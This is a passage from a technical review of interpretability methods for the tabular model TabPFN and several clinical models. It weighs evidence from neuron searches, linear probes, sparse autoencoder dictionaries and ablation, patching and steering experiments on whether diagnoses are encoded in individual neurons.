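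Biloš and colleagues got a very different result for version 2. Their probes were right in only 47% of cases at layer 8 and 78% at layer 9. The results probably differ because they trained their probes on the labelled rows, whereas Balef and colleagues set aside half of the training rows and passed them to the model as new rows without their outcomes. The target vector of a labelled row starts from its known outcome, so a probe can learn to read that outcome directly. This fails on new rows, which start with a placeholder. At layer 2, the probe was right in 29% of cases, while always guessing the most common class would have been right in about half.

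A probe can also fail even when the layer contains the information. In Biloš and colleagues' study, probes on the last layer were right in 60% of cases, while TabPFN's own output step, which starts from that layer, was right in 85%. For diagnosis codes, a researcher should therefore train the probe on new patients rather than the labelled ones, and should not treat one failed probe as proof that the layer does not encode the diagnosis.

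### Whether a neuron keeps its meaning

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether TabPFN encodes a coefficient in the same way for every table. They ran the model separately on many tables, each with its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$, pooled the activations and trained one probe on them. The probe did poorly even on its training data. When they merged the tables into one, with an extra column identifying each row's pair of coefficients, the probe did well on new rows. They conclude that TabPFN encodes the coefficients differently for each table.

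The two experiments differ in more than the number of tables, which weakens this evidence. In the pooled version, the probe received the activations of all rows of a table as one long list. With 100 rows and two vectors per row, the list would contain 38,400 numbers, and the same position would correspond to an unrelated row in each table. A linear probe could easily fail on such data even if the code never changed. The success with the merged table is also open to doubt because, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, the probe may have identified each row's group and looked up that group's coefficients. Testing the probe on groups left out of training entirely would rule this out.

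There are still good reasons to expect the code to depend on the labelled rows. TabPFN uses them to rescale each column, so the heart rate of 118 that became 2 in the earlier example would become 1.15 if the labelled patients were sicker, with a mean heart rate of 95 and a standard deviation of 20. The target vector then takes information from these rows in every layer.

The forecast must take the same form for every table because the output step always uses the same weights. Balef and colleagues trained a separate output step for each layer on artificial tables, and these steps worked well on real tables, even in early layers. Nothing similar requires TabPFN to keep a diagnosis in one place.

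Neuron 113 in layer 12 may therefore stand for congenital malformations only when TabPFN predicts intensive care using the 2,712 labelled visits that Knauer and Rodner gave it. Neither they nor Knauer and colleagues report repeating their search with other labelled visits for the same task. Knauer and colleagues found the code F32 for three tasks, but their list of codes does not show whether they found it in the same neuron each time.

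The test is cheap, since TabPFN needs no retraining:

1. Draw 20 different samples of labelled visits for one task. Keep the new patients, the order of the columns and the random vectors that mark the columns the same.
2. Repeat the neuron search with each sample and note which of the 192 coordinates wins for each code.
3. Train a whole-layer probe on the activations from one sample and apply it, unchanged, to those from the others.
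4. Train a new probe for each sample and compare.

If the winners were random, each of the 190 pairs of samples would have a 1 in 192 chance of agreeing, so we would expect about one agreement per code. If the same coordinate wins nearly every time, the label is stable for this task. If the unchanged probe fails but the new ones succeed, TabPFN still encodes the information, but in a different place. If the new probes fail too, the layer probably doesn't encode the diagnosis, or at least not in a form that a linear probe can read.

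A neuron that consistently ranks first for a diagnosis could still be tracking the model's forecast. To check this, the researcher can keep the same labelled patients and change only the outcome being predicted, for example from intensive care to admission. A neuron that tracks the diagnosis should stay linked to its code, while one that tracks the forecast should change with the forecast.

A separate test should change only the random column vectors. Biloš and colleagues found that version 2 predicts just as well on average when they set the weights that process these vectors to zero. Researchers could therefore remove this source of variation and see whether the winners become more stable.

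### Information that the model does not use

The standard objection to probing is that a probe may find information that the model does not use in its predictions. Every layer of TabPFN could encode whether a patient has depression without this affecting its predictions of which patients will need intensive care. An auditor who relied on the probe would then suspect a bias that does not exist.

A related worry is that the probe itself learns the diagnosis from whatever the layer contains. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to address this in 2019. In their version for language models, every word gets a random label that it keeps wherever it occurs, so a probe can predict the labels only by memorising words. If it does almost as well on this task as on the real one, its success is little evidence about the model. For diagnoses, a researcher could give a random label to each combination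 of age group, sex and main complaint, and check how well the probe learns these labels. The same idea would help with the merged arithmetic tables, by giving each group made-up coefficients unrelated to its data. If the probe read those equally well, it would only be recognising groups.

Gurnee and colleagues argue that sparse probes are less prone to this problem because a probe with only a few weights can memorise very little. That makes the left end of the curve, where probes have few weights, more trustworthy than the right.

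Control tasks can show that the information was in the layer before the probe was trained, but not that TabPFN uses it, so they do not answer the original objection. When Biloš and colleagues switched off the feed-forward part of layer 9, the accuracy of a probe trained on the intact network fell from 78% to 45%. In a similar test on 11 tables, a new probe trained on the altered activations lost only about 6 percentage points. Most of the information was still in the layer, but in a form that a probe fitted to the intact network could not use. TabPFN's later layers are also fitted to the intact network, so they may not be able to use it either. Shi and colleagues accordingly place a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of claims about a feature. The higher levels require changing the feature inside the network and measuring the effect on the predictions.

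## Evidence from learned dictionaries of features

Neuron searches and probes both start from a list of diagnoses, so they can only find concepts that someone has already named. A sparse autoencoder instead learns directions that recur in a network's activations, and a researcher then works out what each one represents. This method can therefore find concepts that have no ICD code.

Nobody appears to have published a sparse autoencoder for TabPFN. The clinical evidence comes from models that process sequences of hospital events, laboratory results, medical images, heart signals or written notes. Of these, only the laboratory model has input that resembles a table.

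### How a sparse autoencoder works

Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, studied FlatASCEND, a transformer with 14.5 million parameters that predicts the next event in a patient's hospital record. Each event, such as a high troponin result or a dose of warfarin, enters the model as one token, and at every layer each token has a vector $h$ of 384 activations. The autoencoder converts this vector into 3,072 feature values:

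$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}},\ 16).$$

Before the TopK step, each feature is a weighted sum of the 384 neurons plus a constant, much like a linear probe. TopK keeps the 16 largest sums and sets the other 3,056 to zero. A second step rebuilds the original vector from the features that remain:

$$\hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and the columns together form the dictionary. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the reconstruction error $\|h - \hat h\|^2$. It uses no diagnosis labels and leaves FlatASCEND itself unchanged.

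The limit on active features makes the learned directions meaningful. In the four-neuron example of a distributed code, shock had the pattern (1, 1, 1, 1), heart failure (1, 1, −1, −1) and depression (1, −1, 1, −1). Suppose every patient has exactly one of these diagnoses and the autoencoder can use only one feature per patient. A dictionary of the three patterns then reconstructs every patient perfectly. If each feature is instead a single neuron, the autoencoder can reproduce only one of the four values for a patient in shock, giving (1, 0, 0, 0), for example, and missing three quarters of the vector's squared length. Training therefore favours the diagnosis patterns, even though it uses no diagnosis labels.

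Dictionary learning works only for concepts that are usually absent and that vary separately. If shock and heart failure always occurred together, one feature for their sum would be enough. A quantity that every patient has, such as age, fits the method badly because it would use one of the few features that can be active at once for every patient.

### What a successful dictionary would establish

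If a dictionary feature detects a diagnosis much better than any neuron does, the network's information about that diagnosis lies along a direction that doesn't align with any single neuron, which would be evidence against a localised code.

The dictionary can also measure how widely a feature is spread. If its direction has length 1 and entries $w_1, \dots, w_m$, the quantity

$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^4}$$

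is an effective number of neurons. It is 1 for a direction along one neuron and 4 for the shock pattern above. For a random direction across TabPFN's 192 neurons it would be about 65. A low value for a feature that detects heart failure would be good evidence of a localised code, and it would take only a few lines of code to calculate.

A successful dictionary would not distinguish between the other accounts as easily. The patterns in the four-neuron example are orthogonal, so an autoencoder can find them even without superposition. A dictionary of 3,072 features for 384 neurons also does not prove that the network stores 3,072 things, because the researcher chose that number. A feature that matches shock may only track heart rate, so it needs the same comparison with the raw inputs as a neuron or a probe.

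### From single events to clinical patterns in FlatASCEND

Sainsbury and colleagues trained separate dictionaries for ten points in the network, from the input (layer 0) to the output. They did this for MIMIC-IV and for INSPECT, a collection of outpatient records. The INSPECT features changed greatly with depth:

| | Layer 0 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Features that respond to a single type of token | 45.7% | 0.5% |
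| Average number of token types per feature | 2.9 | 29.9 |
| Features confined to one category, such as laboratory results or drugs | 85.3% | 4.4% |
| Variance that the dictionary reconstructs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Features that recur when training restarts from other random weights | 42.3% | 21.0% |

At layer 0, the model has not yet combined information across events, so each vector can hold little besides its own event. By layer 6, some features combined events that a clinician would group together. In MIMIC-IV, one feature responded to benzodiazepines, opioids and propofol, which are used to keep ventilated patients sedated. Another responded mainly to high troponin, a sign of heart damage, along with high white blood cell counts and electrolyte replacement. This second feature predicted death better than any other single feature.

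Sainsbury and colleagues interpret the growing number of tokens per feature as increasing abstraction. That is plausible, but a feature that mixed 30 unrelated events would have the same count as one that grouped 30 related events. They also report that 92.2% of layer 6 features got more than half of their activation from one category. This is hard to interpret without knowing how common each category is. If laboratory results made up 70% of all events, a feature that activated at random would also get more than half of its activation from them.

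Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, are less optimistic about ordinary sparse autoencoders, which they say often recover features tied to single tokens. This is true of FlatASCEND's layer 0 but not its layer 6. For five models of intensive care records, Yeo and colleagues built an autoencoder whose features each cover a limited set of measurements and a few windows of time. Four clinicians gave these features average plausibility ratings between 4.07 and 4.40. However, the training also rewards features that stay within one clinical system, such as the kidneys, so some of that plausibility comes from the autoencoder's design rather than from the models.

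### What the dictionary loses

If the features capture the patient information in FlatASCEND's activations, they should predict death about as well as the activations do. Sainsbury and colleagues averaged the features and the activations separately over each patient's events in the first 48 hours of the stay, then fitted a logistic regression to each set of averages. They compared both with counts of each type of event.

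| Records | Dictionary features | Original activations | Event counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 |
| eICU, from 208 other hospitals | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 |

On MIMIC-IV, the features had a lower AUC than event counts, which require no neural network. The dictionary reconstructs 89.5% of the variance at this layer, so either the remaining 10.5% must matter for predicting death or the features hold the information in a form that a linear model uses less well. The loss on eICU was small and within statistical uncertainty.

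When the researchers used the whole stay instead, the features did better than the original activations, with an AUC of 0.997 against 0.975 on MIMIC-IV. But records of a whole stay contain events that nearly reveal the outcome, such as an order for comfort care. A sparse dictionary may isolate one such event well but be poor at combining many weak signs. The features also did badly at predicting length of stay on INSPECT, where they explained 13% of the variance, compared with 67% for the original activations.

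This matters for TabPFN because its forecast from triage data probably depends on many weak signs, such as a slightly fast pulse in an older patient with two recent admissions. An auditor who finds no feature for a diagnosis in a dictionary could not rule out that the layer encodes it.

### Concepts that have no ICD code

The sedation feature in FlatASCEND describes a treatment, so no diagnosis code corresponds to it. *Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine learning conference ICML, makes the broader claim that a transformer trained on sequences of clinical events from MIMIC-IV learned a clinical ontology, or system of categories, distinct from the ICD. The researchers reached this conclusion after using a language model to describe the dictionary features. They also report that the features align with ICD-based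 diagnoses held back for testing.

These two findings are compatible because a feature can be associated with a diagnosis code without dividing patients the way the code does. For example, fluid build-up is common in heart failure (I50), chronic kidney disease (N18) and cirrhosis (K74), so a feature for it would be associated with all three, although the ICD puts them under different letters.

A neuron for such a concept would look unselective in both TabPFN searches. Suppose a neuron follows fluid build-up perfectly and has a saliency of 0.2 for each of the three codes and 0.01 for each of the other 279 middle-level codes. Its selectivity for heart failure is

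$$\frac{0.2}{3 \times 0.2 + 279 \times 0.01} \approx 0.06.$$

A neuron that followed the code for heart failure perfectly, with 0.01 for every other code, would have a selectivity of 0.26. Another neuron could be just as specialised, but in something that the ICD does not treat as one category. The finding that most of TabPFN's neurons are not selective for ICD codes is therefore not evidence that they are unselective in general.

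TabPFN's features are also less likely than the MIMIC-IV transformer's to match ICD categories, because TabPFN was trained mostly or entirely on artificial tables. Its features may instead represent statistical categories, such as patients whose vital signs are unusual in several ways at once.

*Glyph* (Holland, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed examples from abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results. Its laboratory model is the closest of the clinical models to a tabular one. It reads the values and times of up to 350 types of test from the year before a scan and summarises them in 768 numbers. Unlike TabPFN, it learned from real patients' results, by filling in values that the researchers had hidden. The dictionary has room for 8,192 features, with 40 active per patient, and the researchers found 627 in use.

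Some of these features were broad and others narrow. A feature for low blood cell counts was associated with 89 of 141 diagnoses that patients received one to four years later, and those 89 spanned 10 of 11 disease groups. After adjustment for patient characteristics and other features, 45 of the associations remained. A feature for impaired kidney function was associated with only seven later diagnoses, all of them kidney conditions. A search that scored features by their selectivity for diagnosis codes would find the kidney feature but miss the blood count feature, although both have a clear clinical meaning.

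Holland and colleagues also compared their features from all three sources with phecodes, which are groups of related ICD codes. The phecodes had about 3.4 times as many significant associations with later disease, but 49.1% of these held up in other patients from the same hospital, compared with 69.3% for the features. The comparison favours the features somewhat, because the researchers chose the 141 diagnoses based on how well the original models could predict them. It still suggests that the features contain clinical information that the codes lack.

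### Testing an unnamed concept

The claim that a seemingly unselective neuron is selective for some unnamed concept needs a test that could prove it wrong. Holland and colleagues gave a language model data from 20 patients in whom a feature was highly active and 20 in whom it was not, and asked it to describe what set the first group apart. The model then used this description to classify 40 new patients, presented in random order, by whether they had the feature. The researchers counted a feature as interpretable if at least 75% of the answers were correct. Among features associated with later disease, 88.6% of those from radiology reports and 52.5% of those from CT scans passed.

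Researchers could apply the same test to TabPFN's raw neurons. If descriptions of the neurons predicted their activations in new patients, many neurons would have a meaning that the ICD search missed. If descriptions predicted the activations of dictionary features but not those of neurons, that would support a code spread over many neurons. Researchers would also need to compare the neurons with the 64 input columns, since a neuron described perfectly by "patients with many recent admissions" may only copy one column.

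### Dictionary features compared with raw neurons

Few studies score neurons and dictionary features on the same concepts. Duan, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *CADENCE*, did so for a transformer that reads electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. They trained a dictionary of 8,192 features, with an average of 128 active, on vectors of 768 numbers, and looked for the neuron and the feature that best detected each of 16 diagnoses. In the last layer, the best neuron for each diagnosis had an average AUC of 0.78, and the best feature 0.88. A probe on all the neurons reached 0.93. The best neuron fell well short of the probe, as we would expect if the diagnoses were spread over several neurons.

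However, the reported gap between features and neurons is probably too large. Duan and colleagues appear to have picked the best feature on the same recordings they used to score it, and they had over ten times as many features as neurons to pick from, which would raise the best score even if the features were random directions. If the signals are normally distributed, the best of 8,192 random directions should have an AUC of about 0.82, compared with 0.78 for the best of 768. The larger pool would then account for about 0.04 of the 0.10 difference, leaving about 0.06 attributable to the dictionary.

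How they summarised each recording could explain some of the remaining difference between the features and single neurons. They took each feature's highest value over the whole recording, because an average would dilute brief events such as an early heartbeat, but they averaged the original activations for the probe. If they also averaged the single neurons, that put the neurons at a disadvantage unrelated to how the network encodes diagnoses. A fair comparison would summarise features and neurons the same way and include 8,192 random directions.

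*Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model* studies a model that reads the gene activity of individual cells. It compares the share of dictionary features that have a recognisable meaning with the share of neurons that do. Comparing only the best feature with the best neuron would favour the dictionary, because it has more units to choose from. About 64% of the dictionary features had a significant link to a known biological function, compared with about 34% of the neurons. The dictionary features were clearly easier to interpret, but a third of the neurons could also be interpreted individually.

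Duan and colleagues see their result as direct evidence that the ECG model stores concepts in superposition. But features would also detect concepts better than neurons if the code were distributed without superposition.

The number of features in Glyph points in the other direction. Each of its dictionaries had room for 8,192 features, but fewer came into use than the original vectors had dimensions:

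| Data | Dimensions | Features in use |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory results | 768 | 627 |
| CT scans | 2,048 | 343 |
| Radiology reports | 4,096 | 3,315 |

In principle, each of these features could have its own orthogonal direction. The dictionaries were trained on only 15,331 scans and their reports and results, so they may have missed many rare concepts. But the findings give no reason to assume superposition in these models, including the laboratory model, which is the most like TabPFN.

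### Models that read clinical notes

The match between features and ICD codes is very different in language models. In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) ran eleven open models from the Qwen and Gemma families on hospital discharge notes. They labelled each note by its main diagnosis, using 17 broad ICD-9 chapters. For each chapter, they chose the best dictionary feature on half of the notes and tested it on the other half. At the best layer, single features reached AUCs of 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen models and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma models. A probe on the whole layer reached 0.90 to 0.93 in ten of the eleven models.

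In the best cases, a single feature was almost as good as a probe, which shows that the information can be concentrated in one direction. That direction may still be spread widely across the neurons, because each feature is a weighted sum of thousands of them. Similar performance from a single neuron would indicate a localised code, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues do not seem to have tested individual neurons.

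There are two reasons not to expect the same from TabPFN. First, hospital coders assign diagnosis codes partly from discharge notes, which usually state the diagnosis in words. The models were also trained on a great deal of medical text, whereas TabPFN gets 64 numbers from triage and no medical text. Second, broad chapters are an easier target than the hundreds of narrower codes in the TabPFN searches. Vaidyanathan and colleagues chose chapters partly because sparse dictionaries handle fine distinctions less well.

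In the published list of chapters, the names and code ranges do not match from the seventh chapter on. For example, the list labels codes 460 to 519 as diseases of the circulatory system, but in ICD-9 they are respiratory diseases. If the researchers grouped the notes by code range, each group is still a real ICD chapter and the AUCs remain valid, but a feature labelled "circulatory" would detect respiratory disease.

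The models and dictionaries differ considerably in size:

| Study | What the model reads | Neurons per vector | Dictionary size | Features active at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sainsbury and colleagues | Sequences of hospital events | 384 | 3,072 | 16 |
| Holland and colleagues (laboratory model) | Laboratory results and their times | 768 | 8,192 | 40 |
| Duan and colleagues | ECG signals | 768 | 8,192 | 128 on average |
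| Vaidyanathan and colleagues | Discharge notes | 2,560 to 5,376 | 16,384 to 131,072 | 100 in the Qwen models |

### Whether the features belong to the network

A dictionary is learned, so some of its features may reflect the autoencoder more than the network it describes. Sainsbury and colleagues trained theirs three times from different random starting weights and matched the features one to one across runs. In layer 6, only 21% of features matched with a cosine similarity above 0.7 in every pair of runs. They advise against treating individual features as stable, and the troponin feature might not appear in another run.

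Still, 21% is far more than chance would give. Two random directions in 384 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of around ±0.05 and would almost never reach 0.7. The roughly 650 recurring features must reflect some real structure in the activations. A researcher could analyse only these, but that would discard most of the dictionary.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues trained a new dictionary for one model and found that its directions for the 17 chapters had an average cosine similarity of 0.835 with those from an older dictionary. This similarity doesn't show that the two dictionaries learned the same features, because the researchers calculated each direction from the average difference in all features between notes inside and outside the chapter. Any two dictionaries that reconstruct the activations well will roughly reproduce the average difference in activations, so they will agree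 on this direction even if they have no individual features in common.

Good reconstruction of a network's activations also does not show that a dictionary has found the network's own concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov et al., 2026) compared ordinary dictionaries with ones that could barely learn their directions. In one version, each direction started at random and had to stay within a fixed angle of its starting point throughout training. With these nearly random directions, the dictionaries explained as much variance as fully trained ones of a common type, and only 6% less than fully trained versions of the same design.

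Near-random dictionaries would not produce features that recur across runs, though, because each run would start from different directions. A feature therefore deserves more trust if it reappears when the dictionary is retrained from different starting weights and also detects its concept better than the best feature of a near-random dictionary of the same size. None of the clinical studies reports both checks.

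### Features that split

The number of features for a concept depends partly on the size of the dictionary. A large dictionary may replace a general feature for heart failure with several narrower ones, for example for patients with low oxygen, with kidney disease or with an irregular pulse. Researchers call this feature splitting. It can make a concept look more scattered than it is. Suppose a network has one direction that identifies heart failure perfectly, but the dictionary splits it into four features that each cover a quarter of the patients and never activate for anyone else. The AUC of each feature is then only

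$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.5 = 0.625,$$

because the other three quarters of the patients with heart failure have the same value of zero as patients without it.

FlatASCEND's layer 0 probably contains many such fragments or duplicates. If the 45.7% of features that respond to a single token type is a share of the whole dictionary, that would be about 1,400 features, or an average of more than six for each of the 220 token types in the INSPECT version of the model. The roughly 650 stable features in layer 6 may also include duplicates, so they are not evidence of superposition even though they outnumber the 384 dimensions.

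Holland and colleagues tried to prevent splitting with a Matryoshka autoencoder, which is trained to reconstruct the activations from each of four nested sets of features: the first 128, the first 512, the first 2,048 and all 8,192. This pushes broad concepts into the early features and leaves finer distinctions to the later ones. The laboratory dictionary still has several features that the language model described as low albumin, and two that it described as low albumin with anaemia.

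Dictionary features can also mix concepts, or one concept can be spread over several features, just as with neurons. One laboratory feature was described as "hypocalcaemia or neutrophilia", meaning low calcium or a high count of certain white blood cells, which have no obvious connection. No single feature captured the loss of protein in urine, an important sign of kidney disease, and patients with severe protein loss instead activated several features related to low albumin.

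### A dictionary for TabPFN

A sparse autoencoder for one layer of TabPFN would be small, which weakens the objection that the method takes too much computing power. With the ratio of features to neurons used for FlatASCEND, it would have 1,536 features for 192 neurons and about 590,000 weights. The 88,287 test visits in the newer search would provide training data.

The limit on active features would need more thought. Earlier measurements suggest that the vectors in a typical layer of TabPFN version 2 vary along only about 10 to 42 separate patterns. With 20 patterns, 16 active features could rebuild a vector almost completely using any directions that differed enough from one another, so training would no longer have to find meaningful ones. A limit of two to four features might work better, although it would favour yes-or-no conditions over age, vital signs and the forecast, which vary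 in every patient.

The researcher could then apply the same saliency and selectivity test to the dictionary features as to the neurons, choosing the best features and neurons on one group of patients and scoring them on another. The 64 input columns and a near-random dictionary would serve as controls. The researcher would also have to test the dictionary with new samples of labelled visits, because TabPFN may encode the same condition differently when those visits change.

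Testing the method on artificial tables like those Gupta and colleagues used for their probes would show whether it works on TabPFN at all. A researcher could add a condition that has no column of its own but affects 2% of rows, shifts several columns slightly and raises the risk of the outcome, much as shock does. If a feature tracked the condition better than any single neuron or column did, and about as well as a probe on the whole layer, the method would be worth trying on real diagnoses.

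## Evidence from interventions

Neuron searches, probes and dictionaries can show that a layer's activations are associated with a diagnosis. To find out whether TabPFN uses that information, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the predictions change.

### Why a selective neuron may not matter

Suppose that raising neuron $i$'s activation by one, with the rest of its layer held constant, changes the log-odds of intensive care by $g_i$. Replacing the activation $x_i$ with a constant $c$ then changes the log-odds by roughly

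$$\Delta \approx g_i\,(c - x_i).$$

Selectivity depends only on how $x_i$ varies with the diagnoses. The size of $g_i$ depends on what later layers do with the neuron, which a neuron search does not measure. A neuron that varies perfectly with depression could therefore have a $g_i$ of zero, while a neuron with low selectivity that varies with age could affect almost every prediction.

A neuron can also seem unimportant even though it carries information that the model uses. If a second neuron holds a copy and later layers use the larger of the two values, removing either one changes nothing. In TabPFN, later layers may also be able to recover the missing information from the other columns' vectors.

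Researchers use three main kinds of intervention:

| Intervention | What the researcher does | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Replaces an activation so that it no longer carries information about the patient | The prediction depends on this activation |
| Activation patching | Copies an activation from one run of the model into another | The activation carries enough information to move the prediction towards that of the first run |
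| Steering | Adds a chosen direction to the activations | A push in this direction changes the prediction, whether or not the model normally relies on it |

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) ablates a neuron by setting it to zero, to its average over a separate set of inputs, or to its value on a different input. The choice matters because the neuron may never normally be zero. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), setting activations to zero can cause artificial disruptions. However, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) found that using the mean did more damage than using zero in an image classifier. The classifier's units passed through a ReLU, so zero was probably a common value. TabPFN's running vector has no such threshold, and if a neuron always lies between 2 and 3, setting it to zero would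 put it far outside its normal range. The mean is therefore the safer choice for TabPFN.

### Selective neurons in image classifiers

Researchers have studied the link between selectivity and importance most closely in image classifiers. Morcos and colleagues measured a unit's selectivity as

$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is its average activation for the class that activates it most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all other classes. They then ablated units one at a time. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a larger network for photographs it was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less damage, mainly in the early layers. Using mutual information instead of selectivity gave similar results, which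 is relevant here because both TabPFN searches rely on mutual information.

Removing a single unit can barely change a network's overall accuracy but greatly reduce its accuracy on particular classes. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed a unit that responded to beds from a network that recognises 365 kinds of places. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it fell by 23% for youth hostels and 15% for bedrooms. With so many classes, the largest drop will be partly due to chance, but chance would not explain why the affected places contain beds. Removing more selective units tended to cause a larger loss for the worst-affected class. Removing the ten most important units for a class cut its accuracy by more than 40% on average, while removing random units made almost no difference.

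Redundancy explains some of the disagreement. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) confirmed that a single unit's selectivity is only weakly linked to its importance, but selective units did seem to matter when the researchers removed many of them in succession.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, trained networks with a penalty on selectivity instead of ablating units. They reduced average selectivity in one network by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, and almost to zero with a loss of about 2%. Weighted sums of units also became less selective, so the selectivity had not simply moved to other axes. Networks can therefore do without selective units, but a network that has them may still use them. Its reliance on them may also change during training. *On the special role of class-selective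 neurons in early training* (2023) found that removing class-selective neurons did more damage early in training than later.

Selectivity is even weaker evidence of importance in TabPFN than in an image classifier, because the classifier has to output the classes its units are selective for, while TabPFN never outputs a diagnosis. But if a TabPFN neuron does matter for patients with depression, averaging over all patients could hide its effect, just as overall accuracy hid the effect of the bed unit.

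### Patching and ablation in TabPFN

*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, a workshop paper from June 2026 by Gupta, Kumar, Mandal and Deshpande, intervened on the version 2.5 model for numerical targets. The researchers used two artificial tables, one with the target $y = ab + c$ and one whose target was the square of the sum of 50 columns. For patching, they altered some input values, restored part of the original activations, and measured how much of the original prediction came back:

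$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\hat y_{\text{patched}} - \hat y_{\text{altered}}}{\hat y_{\text{original}} - \hat y_{\text{altered}}}.$$

Restoring all activations after a given layer brought back about 100% of the prediction at every depth on the first table. This confirms that the patching works, but it is not evidence about how TabPFN encodes information. The later layers work only from the activations they receive, so restoring the original activations has to restore the original prediction. The researchers consider the result consistent with a highly distributed representation, but recovery would also be 100% if a single neuron carried all the relevant information, or if the network were untrained.

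Smaller patches are more informative. With a single test row, restoring the position of its target label brought back 100% of the prediction, and none of the other 264 positions did. When the researchers restored the output of attention across columns for one vector at a time, the altered column mattered most in the first five layers and the target vector mattered most in later ones. The information was therefore concentrated in one vector by the end, though it might still have been spread over all 192 of that vector's neurons. Because the information took several layers to reach the target vector, searching that vector in early layers could miss a concept that TabPFN uses later.

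With 64 test rows, no single position restored the average prediction, so the researchers conclude that the computation has no single location under these conditions. Each additional test row added one position, so each position probably belongs to one row. Restoring one row can repair only one of the 64 predictions, or about 1.6% of the average, however concentrated the computation is within a row.

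The ablations targeted attention heads. In each layer, attention across columns consists of three parallel calculations, called heads, whose results the layer combines. The table gives the largest effect of removing each head, in standard deviations, with the layer in brackets:

| Head | $y = ab + c$ | Squared sum of 50 columns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.015 (13) | 0.023 (15) |
| 1 | 0.016 (12) | 0.035 (17) |
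| 2 | 0.076 (0) | 0.074 (16) |

Head 2 mattered most on both tables, but in very different layers. In layer 0, heads 0 and 2 were selective to almost the same degree, each drawing most of its information from a few vectors, yet removing head 0 had almost no effect. A selective part of TabPFN can therefore be unimportant for the prediction, although selectivity here describes where a head gets its information, not which patients activate a neuron.

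We can't infer from these effects how much a single neuron would matter. Removing a head removes only what that head adds in one layer, while ablating a coordinate of the running vector removes everything earlier layers have accumulated there.

In version 2, a single step, the attention across rows in layer 9, matters far more. When Biloš and colleagues made this attention uniform, so that every labelled row counted equally, average accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, no better than always guessing the most common class. Normally, an average of 92.5% of a new row's attention in this layer goes to its most relevant labelled row. The known outcomes of the labelled rows, weighted by this attention, reproduce TabPFN's accuracy to within 5 percentage points.

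A neuron could thus influence a forecast by changing which past patients TabPFN treats as similar to the new one. Biloš and colleagues count layers from 0, so this step happens in the tenth of the 12 layers. Three of the four neurons that Knauer and Rodner highlighted come before this step. The fourth, neuron 113, is in the last layer and can affect the new patient's forecast only through the final output step. Its effect would therefore be especially easy to measure.

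### Steering TabPFN

The June 2026 study also tried to steer TabPFN on the table with $y = ab + c$. The researchers recorded activations with normal values of $b$ and with $b$ set to zero, and averaged the difference over 512 rows. They then added this direction to the layer 0 activations of new rows at various strengths. Neither this direction nor random directions reduced the error. The direction was fairly stable, with a cosine similarity of 0.71 between estimates from two separate sets of rows.

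They attribute the failure to in-context learning. On this account, TabPFN infers the relationship between $a$, $b$ and $y$ from each table's labelled rows and has no fixed direction for it. This is plausible because the same dependence on labelled rows could explain why some probes fail to transfer between tables.

However, steering would probably have failed on this table even if TabPFN had a fixed direction for $b$. The values of $a$ and $b$ are positive as often as negative, so a code for $b$ or $ab$ would largely cancel out in the average. Replacing $b = 0$ with its true value should also raise the prediction for about half of the rows and lower it for the others, but steering that moves all predictions the same way cannot do both. A diagnosis would be a better test because it is either present or absent. A researcher could calculate the average difference in activations between otherwise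 similar patients with and without depression, and add it to the activations for new patients.

### Interventions in clinical models

The most direct tests of medical concepts come from models in which researchers had already found dictionary features. Sainsbury and colleagues tested whether FlatASCEND's features for a high INR contribute to its predictions for patients on warfarin. Warfarin slows blood clotting, and the INR is a laboratory value that rises as clotting slows. The researchers removed the features, generated patient histories with and without warfarin, and measured how the drug's effect on the INR changed. If the features encode the link between warfarin and the INR, removing them should weaken the effect, making the measured change negative.

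The simplest way to remove a feature is to set it to zero and replace the activations $h$ with the dictionary's reconstruction, but this also adds the reconstruction error. Sainsbury and colleagues therefore also used a version that adds only the intended change,

$$h \leftarrow h + W_{\text{dec}}(z' - z),$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the feature values before and after the intervention. This reduced the noise by a factor of about 86.

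| Intervention | INR features | Random features, mean | Random features, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 6, full reconstruction | +0.034 | +0.011 | −0.09 to +0.09 |
| Layer 6, intended change only | −0.010 | +0.037 | −0.01 to +0.04 |
| Layer 9, intended change only | −0.039 | −0.022 | −0.06 to +0.01 |
| Layer 9, features scaled down | −0.140 | −0.055 | −0.14 to +0.02 |

In three of the four conditions, removing the INR features had a larger effect than removing a random set of features did on average, but in one of these three it strengthened the link with warfarin. None of the effects was significant. The experiment had little chance of finding a significant effect, because each condition had only 10 to 20 random sets for comparison. With 10 sets, even a result more extreme than all of them has a p-value of 1/11, or about 0.09.

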